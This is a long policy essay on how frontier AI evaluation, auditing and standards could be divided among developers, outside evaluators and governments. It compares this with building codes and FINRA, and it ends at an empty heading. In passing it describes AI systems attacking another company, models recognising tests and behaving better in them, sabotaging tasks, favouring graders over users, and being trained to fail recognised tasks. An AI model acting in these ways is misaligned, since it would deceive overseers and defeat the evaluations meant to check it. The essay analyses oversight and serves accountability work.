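The EU, Illinois and the White House have each asked for checks on frontier AI that nobody has fully defined. The AI Act requires developers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the standards bodies haven't supplied a common protocol for testing frontier models. Illinois requires auditors to check frameworks, but there is no agreed set of tests that a framework should contain. The Accord requires an opinion on whether controls work but does not specify how well they have to work.

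According to the Transparency Coalition, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk. It is voluntary, and NIST is updating it. It helps an organisation decide who is responsible for a risk and how to track it, but it doesn't specify how many times to run a hacking test or what result should delay a release. Private standards are also appearing. Desai describes a new service that combines a conventional security audit with technical tests of AI agents every three months. That may suit a company buying an AI agent, but it doesn't set a safety threshold for a frontier model.

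There is a good reason legislators haven't written the missing standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to, and that people don't agree on which risks matter most. A compulsory test that measured the wrong thing could do harm, because developers would spend their effort passing it and the public would trust the result.

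An audit can still be useful before a standard exists. It can show that a developer skipped a promised test, as the tracking data in New Orleans showed skipped inspections. Auditors can also collect examples of good and bad practice for whoever writes the standard. But a clean audit in 2028 may mean only that a company kept its own promises, so readers would have to examine those promises to judge whether the result is reassuring.

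The table shows how each law, proposal or agreement divides the work. "Empty" means that nobody has the job, or that developers are free to ignore whoever has it.

| Instrument | Writing the tests | Making them binding | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Each developer, in its framework | The legislature requires a framework, but no common test | An outside auditor hired by the developer, from 2028 |
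| California SB 53 | Each developer, in its framework | The legislature requires disclosure, but no common test | Empty: no compulsory outside audit, though state bodies can check claims |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups, but only on how auditors should work | Auditors must register | Empty: developers don't have to hire one |
| Virginia HB 797 | Empty: study only | Empty | Empty |
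| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with developers | Empty: voluntary | CAISI, if the developer agrees |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies, in secret | Empty: voluntary | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees |
| White House Accord | Each developer, with shared standards promised | Empty: "morally binding" | An outside auditor hired by the developer, with no set qualifications |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Auditors propose methods and CAISI approves them | Congress, if it passes the law | A licensed auditor hired by the developer |
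| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Independent experts wrote the code, and developers choose many of the tests | EU law sets the duties, but signing the code is voluntary | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions |

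## What outside evaluators of frontier models can see and publish

The companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, but two started early. Since October, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have worked inside Anthropic, and in November OpenAI announced a more restricted scheme with four organisations. These evaluators can examine models and records that the public never sees, but they can't stop a release, and the companies can keep evidence out of the published reports.

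### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo's example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before there was a finished model to test. Apollo wants developers to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Apollo does this work itself, so it benefits from the argument, but the example is good.

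Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR's team has "employee-like access". Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

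Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has traditionally taken no payment from developers for its evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that is also evaluating its models, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the work, may depend much more on the contract.

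METR's first big report after moving in, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern for a report meant to reduce risk.

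METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but no outside expert can see the evidence.

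In May, METR (2026) published a review criticising an Anthropic report, which had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do such research in key fields. METR used non-public material that Anthropic had provided for this review and for an earlier one. The earlier material included five passages cut from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reader of the public report could have questioned the survey, but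 probably couldn't have found the miscounted answer.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The May review is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced METR. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

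### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, sets up something narrower. Each of the four organisations has its own task, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the assessors' own announcements describe:

| Organisation | What it examines | Main terms |
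|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
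| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, since the main audience for the work is OpenAI's staff. It may well make the models safer, but it's a weak form of outside auditing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Those people can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw text in which the models reason. They can also see selected tests, many records of past runs,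 and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. If its people want more, OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and may disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face incident arose before release. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

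Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI doesn't let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can redact confidential evidence behind the finding, which could leave readers with a worrying conclusion and little reason to believe it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits on publication an essential part of the agreement.

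The rules on conversations may matter more than those on documents. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem probably won't call under those conditions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Dade County, a grand jury learned about falsified inspections partly because inspectors talked to it.

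OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The pilots go further than OpenAI's earlier outside testing, which let other organisations try early versions of a model before release. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep Altman's promise.

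### Testing by the British government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't sell its services to developers, and it published its Zero Energy result in its own name on 1 December. It had consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when building its harder ranges. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, one fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra, because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run. AISI disclosed the test's limits, including the disabled safeguards and its own setup error. Without those disclosures, readers might have taken the result as proof that any customer could use Astra to rob a company.

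AISI still needs the developer's help for a test like this one. Only OpenAI can easily provide a version of Astra with the safeguards disabled, so a developer that expected a damaging report could presumably refuse to provide one.

AISI's finding supports OpenAI's earlier "Critical" rating for Astra, though Zero Energy may fall short of the well-defended target in OpenAI's definition because it has strong security controls but no live defenders. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a rating that brings extra duties and bad publicity. Outside confirmation would be more valuable if OpenAI had rated the model lower, or if AISI had tested the safeguards that OpenAI considered good enough for release.

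The institute's report also prompted a response outside OpenAI, from the National Cyber Security Centre, which said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). A private evaluator could publish the same numbers, but companies are more likely to act on a warning from the agency responsible for national cyber security.

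### Why the results are hard to interpret

A smaller test budget could have produced a much lower score. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9, while the median cost was about $168. If AISI had stopped every run at $100, at least half would have ended before the model succeeded, and its score would have fallen from 12 out of 12 to between one and six. The model would still have been just as dangerous to a victim whose attacker had $200 to spend.

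Tests also become too easy. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, and by December two models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected that test to last "for a lot longer". Success rates on Zero Energy, as on ExploitBench, can no longer show whether the next model is stronger.

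The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo reports that its joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. It also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for. These findings don't show how often current models recognise tests in general, and a rate from one set of tests might not apply to another.

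Even so, the effect could be large. A model might sabotage 2% of its tasks in ordinary use, but recognise 90% of tests and behave perfectly in those. An evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would then see, on average, about two cases of sabotage instead of 20, and might conclude that the model was ten times safer than it is.

A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown it can, even if it recognised the test, but a model that fails might be holding back. This problem is worst when evaluators want to know how a model behaves unsupervised. Embedded access should help because Apollo can look for sabotage in records of OpenAI's everyday internal use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo can also study whether a monitor could detect sabotage in the model's written reasoning.

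Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing too soon. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may mean only that the model learned to game the benchmark during training. Her argument applies more to deception than to hacking, because a break-in is easy to recognise. An auditor who signed an opinion that a model is trustworthy would be claiming more than anyone can currently measure.

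### A profession that depends on its clients

Few evaluators have the skill to do this work, and those few depend on developers for access. *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted in Lost Coast Outpost, quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, as saying that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Evaluators can face this pressure even when developers don't pay them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes for broader access in 2027, and a harsh report in January could make that harder to negotiate.

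Many evaluators want rules that would protect them. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described the auditing profession in January, before the embedded schemes began. When developers did share non-public information, they usually did so under individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely saw the terms, and developers could strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The November pilots made more of the contract terms public, but OpenAI still decides most of them.

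The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest, which it considers the best of existing practice, relies heavily on information from the company. The second requires more access and a look at the whole organisation, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's position at Anthropic seems close to this second level. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the paper says the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more auditing, so they deserve credit for being frank about what auditors can't do.

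Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want audit reports to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. Otherwise, an annual audit like those Illinois will require could describe a model the company has already replaced.

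### What a city inspector has that an evaluator lacks

Building codes typically give inspectors a right to enter a site, and if the owner refuses, the city can ask a court for a warrant. METR and Transluce, by contrast, get access to a company's models by invitation, and the company can end the arrangement or decline to renew it. Among the bodies that examine frontier models, the EU's AI Office comes closest to a building inspector, because it can demand information and order a model off the European market.

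A building inspector who finds a dangerous floor can stop construction. If METR found a dangerous model, it could tell Anthropic, try to persuade its leaders, and publish a warning, subject to redactions. Publicity puts some pressure on a company, especially when customers and legislators are paying attention, but it works slowly, and Anthropic could release the model anyway.

In both construction and AI, the party being inspected pays for the inspection. Builders pay through permit fees, but the money goes to the city, and in most places they can't choose a more lenient inspector. States that allow private certifiers weaken this protection. Anthropic, by contrast, chose Accenture and pays it directly. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes one source of pressure, but someone else then has to fund the staff, and donations may not cover every developer and model.

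Evaluators' big advantage over building inspectors is time. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, whereas an inspector in Dade County had less than 17 minutes for each visit. Evaluators can also publish their reasoning at length.

### Evaluations that nobody publishes

Published reports are a poor guide to how often developers suppress bad news. Suppose a developer commissions ten evaluations and five find serious problems. If it allows publication of all five favourable reports but only two critical ones, readers will see two critical reports out of seven, or 29%, when the true share is half. The two critical reports would also make the developer look open. METR's review in May shows that criticism of Anthropic can be published, but not how much criticism from other evaluators goes unpublished.

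The new disclosure rights only partly solve this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That statement covers only what METR examined, not tests that a developer cancelled halfway or the work of evaluators who signed stricter contracts. If Transluce found that an internal-only model behaved badly and OpenAI then abandoned the model, OpenAI's board committee would receive the finding, but Transluce couldn't publish it. Readers would need a list of every evaluation that began, including those that ended without a report, to judge how selective the public record is.

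## Where the comparison with building codes holds and fails

Cities keep records of building inspections, even if some of the entries in New Orleans were false, while nobody keeps a full list of evaluations of frontier models. AI regulators could copy the record-keeping easily enough. Copying the rest of the system makes sense only if the two fields are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that they are runs roughly as follows:

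1. Most people who understand the technology work for the companies that a safety rule would bind.
2. Many governments need the same technical rules, and it would be wasteful for each to write its own.
3. Companies don't reliably follow safety rules unless an outsider checks.
4. When governments adopt a text that experts have drafted, they can make the choices about acceptable risk.
5. In construction, private drafting, public adoption and outside inspection work reasonably well.
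6. Frontier AI is enough like construction for the same division to work.

Conclusion: private experts should draft AI evaluation standards, governments should adopt them, and outside inspectors should check that developers comply.

### What carries over

Companies do hold much of the knowledge. Mueller and Yoo think the private sector as a whole has more technical expertise than regulators, though they add that small firms often can't afford specialists. Testing is a partial exception. NIST has measured the accuracy of private companies' facial recognition software since 2002 and found differences by race and gender, according to *Role of Standards* (2024), a chapter of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. Britain's AISI built Zero Energy. Governments probably need developers' help more with designing safeguards than with writing tests.

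The case for shared rules is also good. Illinois, California and the EU all want developers to manage severe risks, and a developer would rather run one hacking test than three slightly different ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that countries will agree easily, since they differ even over physical safety, and the EU departs from international standards when they don't suit it. But governments could share a test method and set different thresholds, much as states amend the ICC's codes.

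The cases of Dade County and New Orleans show that rules need competent checking. AI companies make mistakes too. For example, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

The record of building codes is good, but it doesn't show that private authors are better than public ones. Some critics wouldn't use the ICC as a model. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) argues that few current codes achieve their aims cost-effectively. It recommends that the ICC revise its codes more slowly, publish benefit–cost analysis and let a small group of well-informed stakeholders decide instead of putting codes to a vote by municipal employees. Better analysis would help in both fields, but a small expert group is riskier for AI because so many of the best-informed people work for developers.

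### Landwehr's building code for software

Carl Landwehr, a computer security researcher at George Washington University, proposed a building code for software. In *A Building Code for Building Code* (2013), he wrote that forty years of research had taught engineers how to make software reliable and fairly secure, but not how to get those lessons into practice.

Landwehr developed the idea in a *Communications of the ACM* column, "We Need a Building Code for Building Code". He argued that security staff were like firefighters in a medieval city where builders kept putting up firetraps. He wanted experts in industry and software security to agree on a code, perhaps with insurers' backing, without waiting for a law. One of his examples was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for more than two years. The software failed to check the limits of a block of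 memory, and automatic tools can find many mistakes of that kind. Landwehr wanted the code to concentrate on such mistakes and leave out anything that only intensive expert review could check, because there would be too few reviewers.

In the slides for his talk *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes*, Landwehr (2013) lists a discussion group's worries about where the comparison might fail: software changes fast, it is more complex than a building, and it is hard to decide who should pay for compliance.

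In November 2014, forty people from industry, government and research met in New Orleans and drafted a code for software in medical devices (Landwehr, 2015, *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda*). The participants preferred that developers use a programming language that makes memory errors impossible. Developers who used another language could follow secure coding rules or add automatic protections, which the group thought gave less assurance. For each item, the draft listed what an evaluator would need to check it. The organisers had planned to cite evidence that each item worked, but left it out, partly because its quality varied so much.

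The engineering association IEEE published the code in 2015, according to the trade magazine 24x7 (2015). Similar documents followed for connected vehicles, power systems and everyday internet-connected devices (Lindqvist and Locasto, 2017, *Building Code for the Internet of Things*). The power systems code went further and required a secure development process. Landwehr and Valdes acknowledged in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (2017) that most companies would find this hard to guarantee, because nearly every product contains software that somebody else wrote.

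Landwehr and Valdes say the medical code continued to prompt standards work in its field. But the medical group had no plans to maintain its code and left open who would decide whether a product complied. The power systems code still needed a permanent home and industry adoption. Forty experts could write a usable draft in a few days, but they couldn't provide a body to update it, a government to adopt it or inspectors to enforce it.

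Landwehr's limit on expert review would also exclude a lot of AI evaluation. An ordinary inspector could check that a developer ran twelve hacking tests and answered an alarm within 30 minutes, but judging whether a model might deceive its overseers requires the scarce experts he wanted to avoid relying on.

TRAILS's *A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures* recently revived the idea, proposing codes for large social media and AI systems. Experts would write the standards, each jurisdiction would decide which to make compulsory, and independent inspectors would check a platform's design. The paper's examples come mainly from social media, where inspectors would study how features such as groups and following spread content. These examples don't help much with deciding whether a model can break into a network.

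### A handful of developers

There are thousands of home builders but only a handful of frontier developers, which changes who can safely write the rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If five developers voted on a standard, three would be a majority. Capping developers at a third of the seats wouldn't solve this. On a committee of 30, three companies could fill all ten developer seats, and they would find it far easier than thousands of builders to agree on a rule that suits them and burdens a smaller rival.

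Fire insurers, a powerful outside group, also wrote building codes, and they lost money when a weak rule let a city burn. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, report that existing policies cover most of the risk from AI agents without pricing it. Insurers have started to exclude that risk, which gives them less reason to pay for better standards.

Having few developers is an advantage for auditing. Sending a team like Apollo's, six people for four months, to each of ten developers would take 20 full-time auditors for a year. A country could easily afford that if it could find the people, but it couldn't put six inspectors in every new house for four months.

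### Known loads and unknown risks

An engineer can calculate whether a floor design will carry the weight a building code requires, but nobody can calculate how likely a model is to help cause a disaster. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts AI with children's booster seats, for which engineers already understand the measurements, the tests and the remedies. Mueller and Yoo make a similar contrast with air pollution, because a regulator can set a numerical limit on emissions, while the risks of AI are often hard to measure simply.

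Past losses don't help insurers much in predicting future losses from AI agents. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers' usual models will always lag behind these agents, which keep acquiring new uses and weaknesses.

This makes standards harder to write, but builders didn't always understand their risks either. Landwehr's slides trace the first American earthquake requirement to the 1925 earthquake in Santa Barbara. Building codes improved because people studied disasters, and an AI standard could improve in the same way if people study smaller incidents rather than wait for a large one.

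If a committee's experts can't agree on any way to show that a system is safe, they can also write a standard that offers no route to approval. The decision to adopt the standard then matters more, because a government that made it compulsory would be keeping a product off the market without proof that it was dangerous. Elected officials should make that decision openly instead of leaving it to a drafting committee.

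### Three-year codes and four-month doublings

The ICC revises its codes every three years. International standards also take about three years from proposal to publication, according to NTIA, and model codes and standards take three to five years to develop, according to WBDG, a building design guide. AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few weeks. Trout and colleagues say the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase, and grow by about 40% during a 60-day government review.

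The difference in speed affects both how standards are written and how they are adopted. A committee could probably keep a three-year schedule for the parts of a standard that change slowly, such as which harms count and who must report them. But someone would need authority to replace the hacking tasks within weeks, and adopting each new version automatically would run into the legal trouble that Pennsylvania had.

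One benefit of replacing AI models quickly is that a new rule can cover most of the models people use within a year or two, as developers retire the old ones. A new building code leaves most old houses unchanged, which is why California's older homes are still vulnerable to fire. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Public rules and secret questions

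People need to be able to read a law to follow it. Private standards already fall short of this, since NTIA found that buying the AI-related standards its commenters cited would cost more than $1,700. Making AI tests freely available creates another problem, because developers could train models on the published questions.

The harm from training a model on a test's answers depends on what the test measures. In a test of hacking ability, it would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which few developers would want. A more worrying possibility is that a developer could train a model to fail tasks it recognises, so that it looks less dangerous than it is.

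Cheating is simpler on tests of safeguards. Suppose a published standard lists 500 requests for help with an attack, and the developer blocks those 500, so the model gets a perfect score. If the model still helps with 5% of other harmful requests, a secret set of 500 of those would reveal about 25 failures.

Most of a standard can still be public. A driving test works this way, since everyone can read the rules of the road but the examiner picks the route. The evaluator could also publish old questions after retiring them, so other experts could check whether they were fair.

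The evaluator would have to keep writing enough good questions. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench tested models on 20 flaws. On a test that small, a model with a true success rate of 70% could easily score 60% or 80%, so a modest drop from the public version wouldn't prove that the first set had leaked.

Secrecy also makes appeals harder. A builder who fails an inspection can measure the window again, but a developer who fails a secret test can't tell whether the questions were faulty. A court or an independent expert could examine the questions in private. Brundage and colleagues want audits to let companies correct factual errors while protecting the criteria against gaming, but those aims conflict when the alleged error is in a secret question.

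### Results that help attackers

A city can make people safer by publishing that a staircase failed inspection, but an AI evaluator may have to withhold the most convincing part of a report. A full record of a successful hacking test could show criminals how to repeat the attack, and the record of a biological test could reveal a missing step in making a weapon. An attacker can use even a bare score to choose which model to try.

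This mainly affects auditing, because the public has to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and publish a shorter one. That is reasonable, but whoever decides what to cut needs to be independent. A developer that controls redactions, as Anthropic did with METR's October report, can mistake information that would hurt its business for information that would endanger the public.

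### One model in many places

Local rules and local inspection suit buildings better than AI models. A roof in Minnesota has to hold more snow than one in Florida, and because a building stands in one town, a local inspector is the obvious person to check it. A model is the same in both states, so fifty state inspectors would mostly repeat each other's work, and each would need experts who are already hard to find.

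The case for local inspection of the model itself is therefore weak. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes government-licensed private bodies that work across state lines, ideally under one national legal standard. This arrangement suits frontier AI better than a copy of city building departments would.

Under national inspection, a careless evaluator of a widely used model could miss a fault that affects people everywhere, whereas a careless building inspector endangers only the people who use one town's buildings. A second evaluator would reduce this risk. If each missed a given fault 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because evaluators may use the same tests and a model may hide the same behaviour from both.

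Some local checking would still be useful because a hospital and a power company might use the same model with different safeguards and give it access to different systems. Inspectors who know those workplaces could check how each one uses the model without retesting the model itself.

The comparison fits adoption less well. A town can refuse to permit a dangerous building, but banning a model doesn't protect it from an attack that someone launches elsewhere with that model, so its residents depend on the rules that other governments adopt.

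### Who decides what is safe enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that industry-led standards bodies have the incentives, understanding or legitimacy to make the value judgements AI requires. NTIA adds that these bodies hesitate to settle policy debates and may not be equipped to do so. They can write a standard that measures a risk without setting an acceptable level. Such a standard lasts longer, but a company can comply with it while running a risk that most people would reject.

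Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that calling many AI evaluations standards gives them an authority they haven't earned. They define a standard as a technical document that experts agree on, often through a recognised body. Many AI evaluations lack such agreement, and AI companies design many themselves. Calling these evaluations standards also moves decisions from people who know about consumer protection or civil rights to people who know about AI. Abdu and Jacobs mention a leaderboard with boxes to tick for "Ethics" and "Fairness", which wrongly implies that a score can settle what those words mean.

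This criticism applies strongly to the White House Accord, under which companies will write their own minimum standards. It applies less to a text that many parties have debated, though the ICC's disputes over electric-ready homes show that a technical committee can also fight over policy.

The usual reply is public adoption, in which experts can propose a hacking test and a legislature can decide what result is acceptable and answer to voters for it. NTIA similarly says that separate legal or regulatory requirements must set norms and make people comply. Mueller and Yoo would add that critics should compare private standards with real governments, because the people best placed to represent public values often lack the technical knowledge to write a workable rule.

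I think adoption by legislatures is necessary, but it provides consent only if legislators can see the choices in a standard and reject them. Most governments change little in the ICC's codes. In an AI standard, a spending limit might hide an important choice. A $100 limit would have at least halved GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Zero Energy, so a legislature that approved one might accept more risk than it realised. The drafters could avoid this by reporting results at several budgets and explaining which attackers could afford each one.

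Even then, a legislature can accept a risk only on behalf of its own voters. If Illinois accepts the risk of an attack, the victims might still live in Kenya.

### Financial audits and credit ratings

Financial auditing is a better model than building inspection for checking AI developers. An auditor examines a whole company, including its confidential records, and publishes an opinion without disclosing those records. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US public companies. But accountants share rules for what counts as income or debt, and AI auditors don't yet have equivalent rules for catastrophic risk.

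Credit rating is closer to predicting that risk. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays the agency's fee, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings on mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Credit ratings are easier to check against events than AI evaluations, though. If an agency gives 1,000 similar bonds a 1% chance of default, about ten should default. But if an evaluator gives each of five models a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the true chance is 10%, there is still about a 59% chance that none of them will.

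## Proposed ways to divide writing, adopting and auditing

Most American proposals for regulating frontier AI also borrow from finance, but their usual model is FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. Google proposed a federally supervised version for AI, and three developers are now planning one without federal supervision. Other proposals would put a public overseer above private auditors, fund each job from a different source, collect tests in a clearinghouse, or have a government agency write the tests.

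### How FINRA works

Brokerage firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), fund it and follow its rules. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, identifies the key features of such bodies as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto their actions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors.

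The public majority hasn't ended complaints that FINRA is soft on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former head of enforcement who thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay FINRA's fines than to comply. SLCG, an economic consulting firm, found that FINRA didn't apply its new "restricted" label to any firm in the first year it had the power, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it may be quick to see misconduct, but it is still surprising that FINRA didn't restrict any firms.

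### The industry's version for AI

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The board in his plan would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, though he doesn't say how many seats each group would get.

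The body Hassabis proposes would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as frontier, whatever country it came from. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. They would also help design the tests, which might change every quarter. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep the questions secret from developers. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

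Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the tests had met that standard. If developers had many votes on the board that decided, the scheme could stay voluntary for a long time. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing, along with independent audits.

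The practical case for an industry body is mostly about money and speed. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows agencies to pay civil servants. A hundred such engineers would cost $100 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford. The body could also replace tests within months, without asking a legislature.

Developers had a more immediate reason to like the idea. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A developer can plan for a known test much more easily than for an official's sudden objection,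 and the public would know what the test was for.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a White House plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the SEC and let Wall Street firms and AI companies set safety standards together. Banks could be useful in the way fire insurers once were, because they would lose money if a model helped someone break into their systems. They have less reason to care about a model that deceives its developer.

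### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

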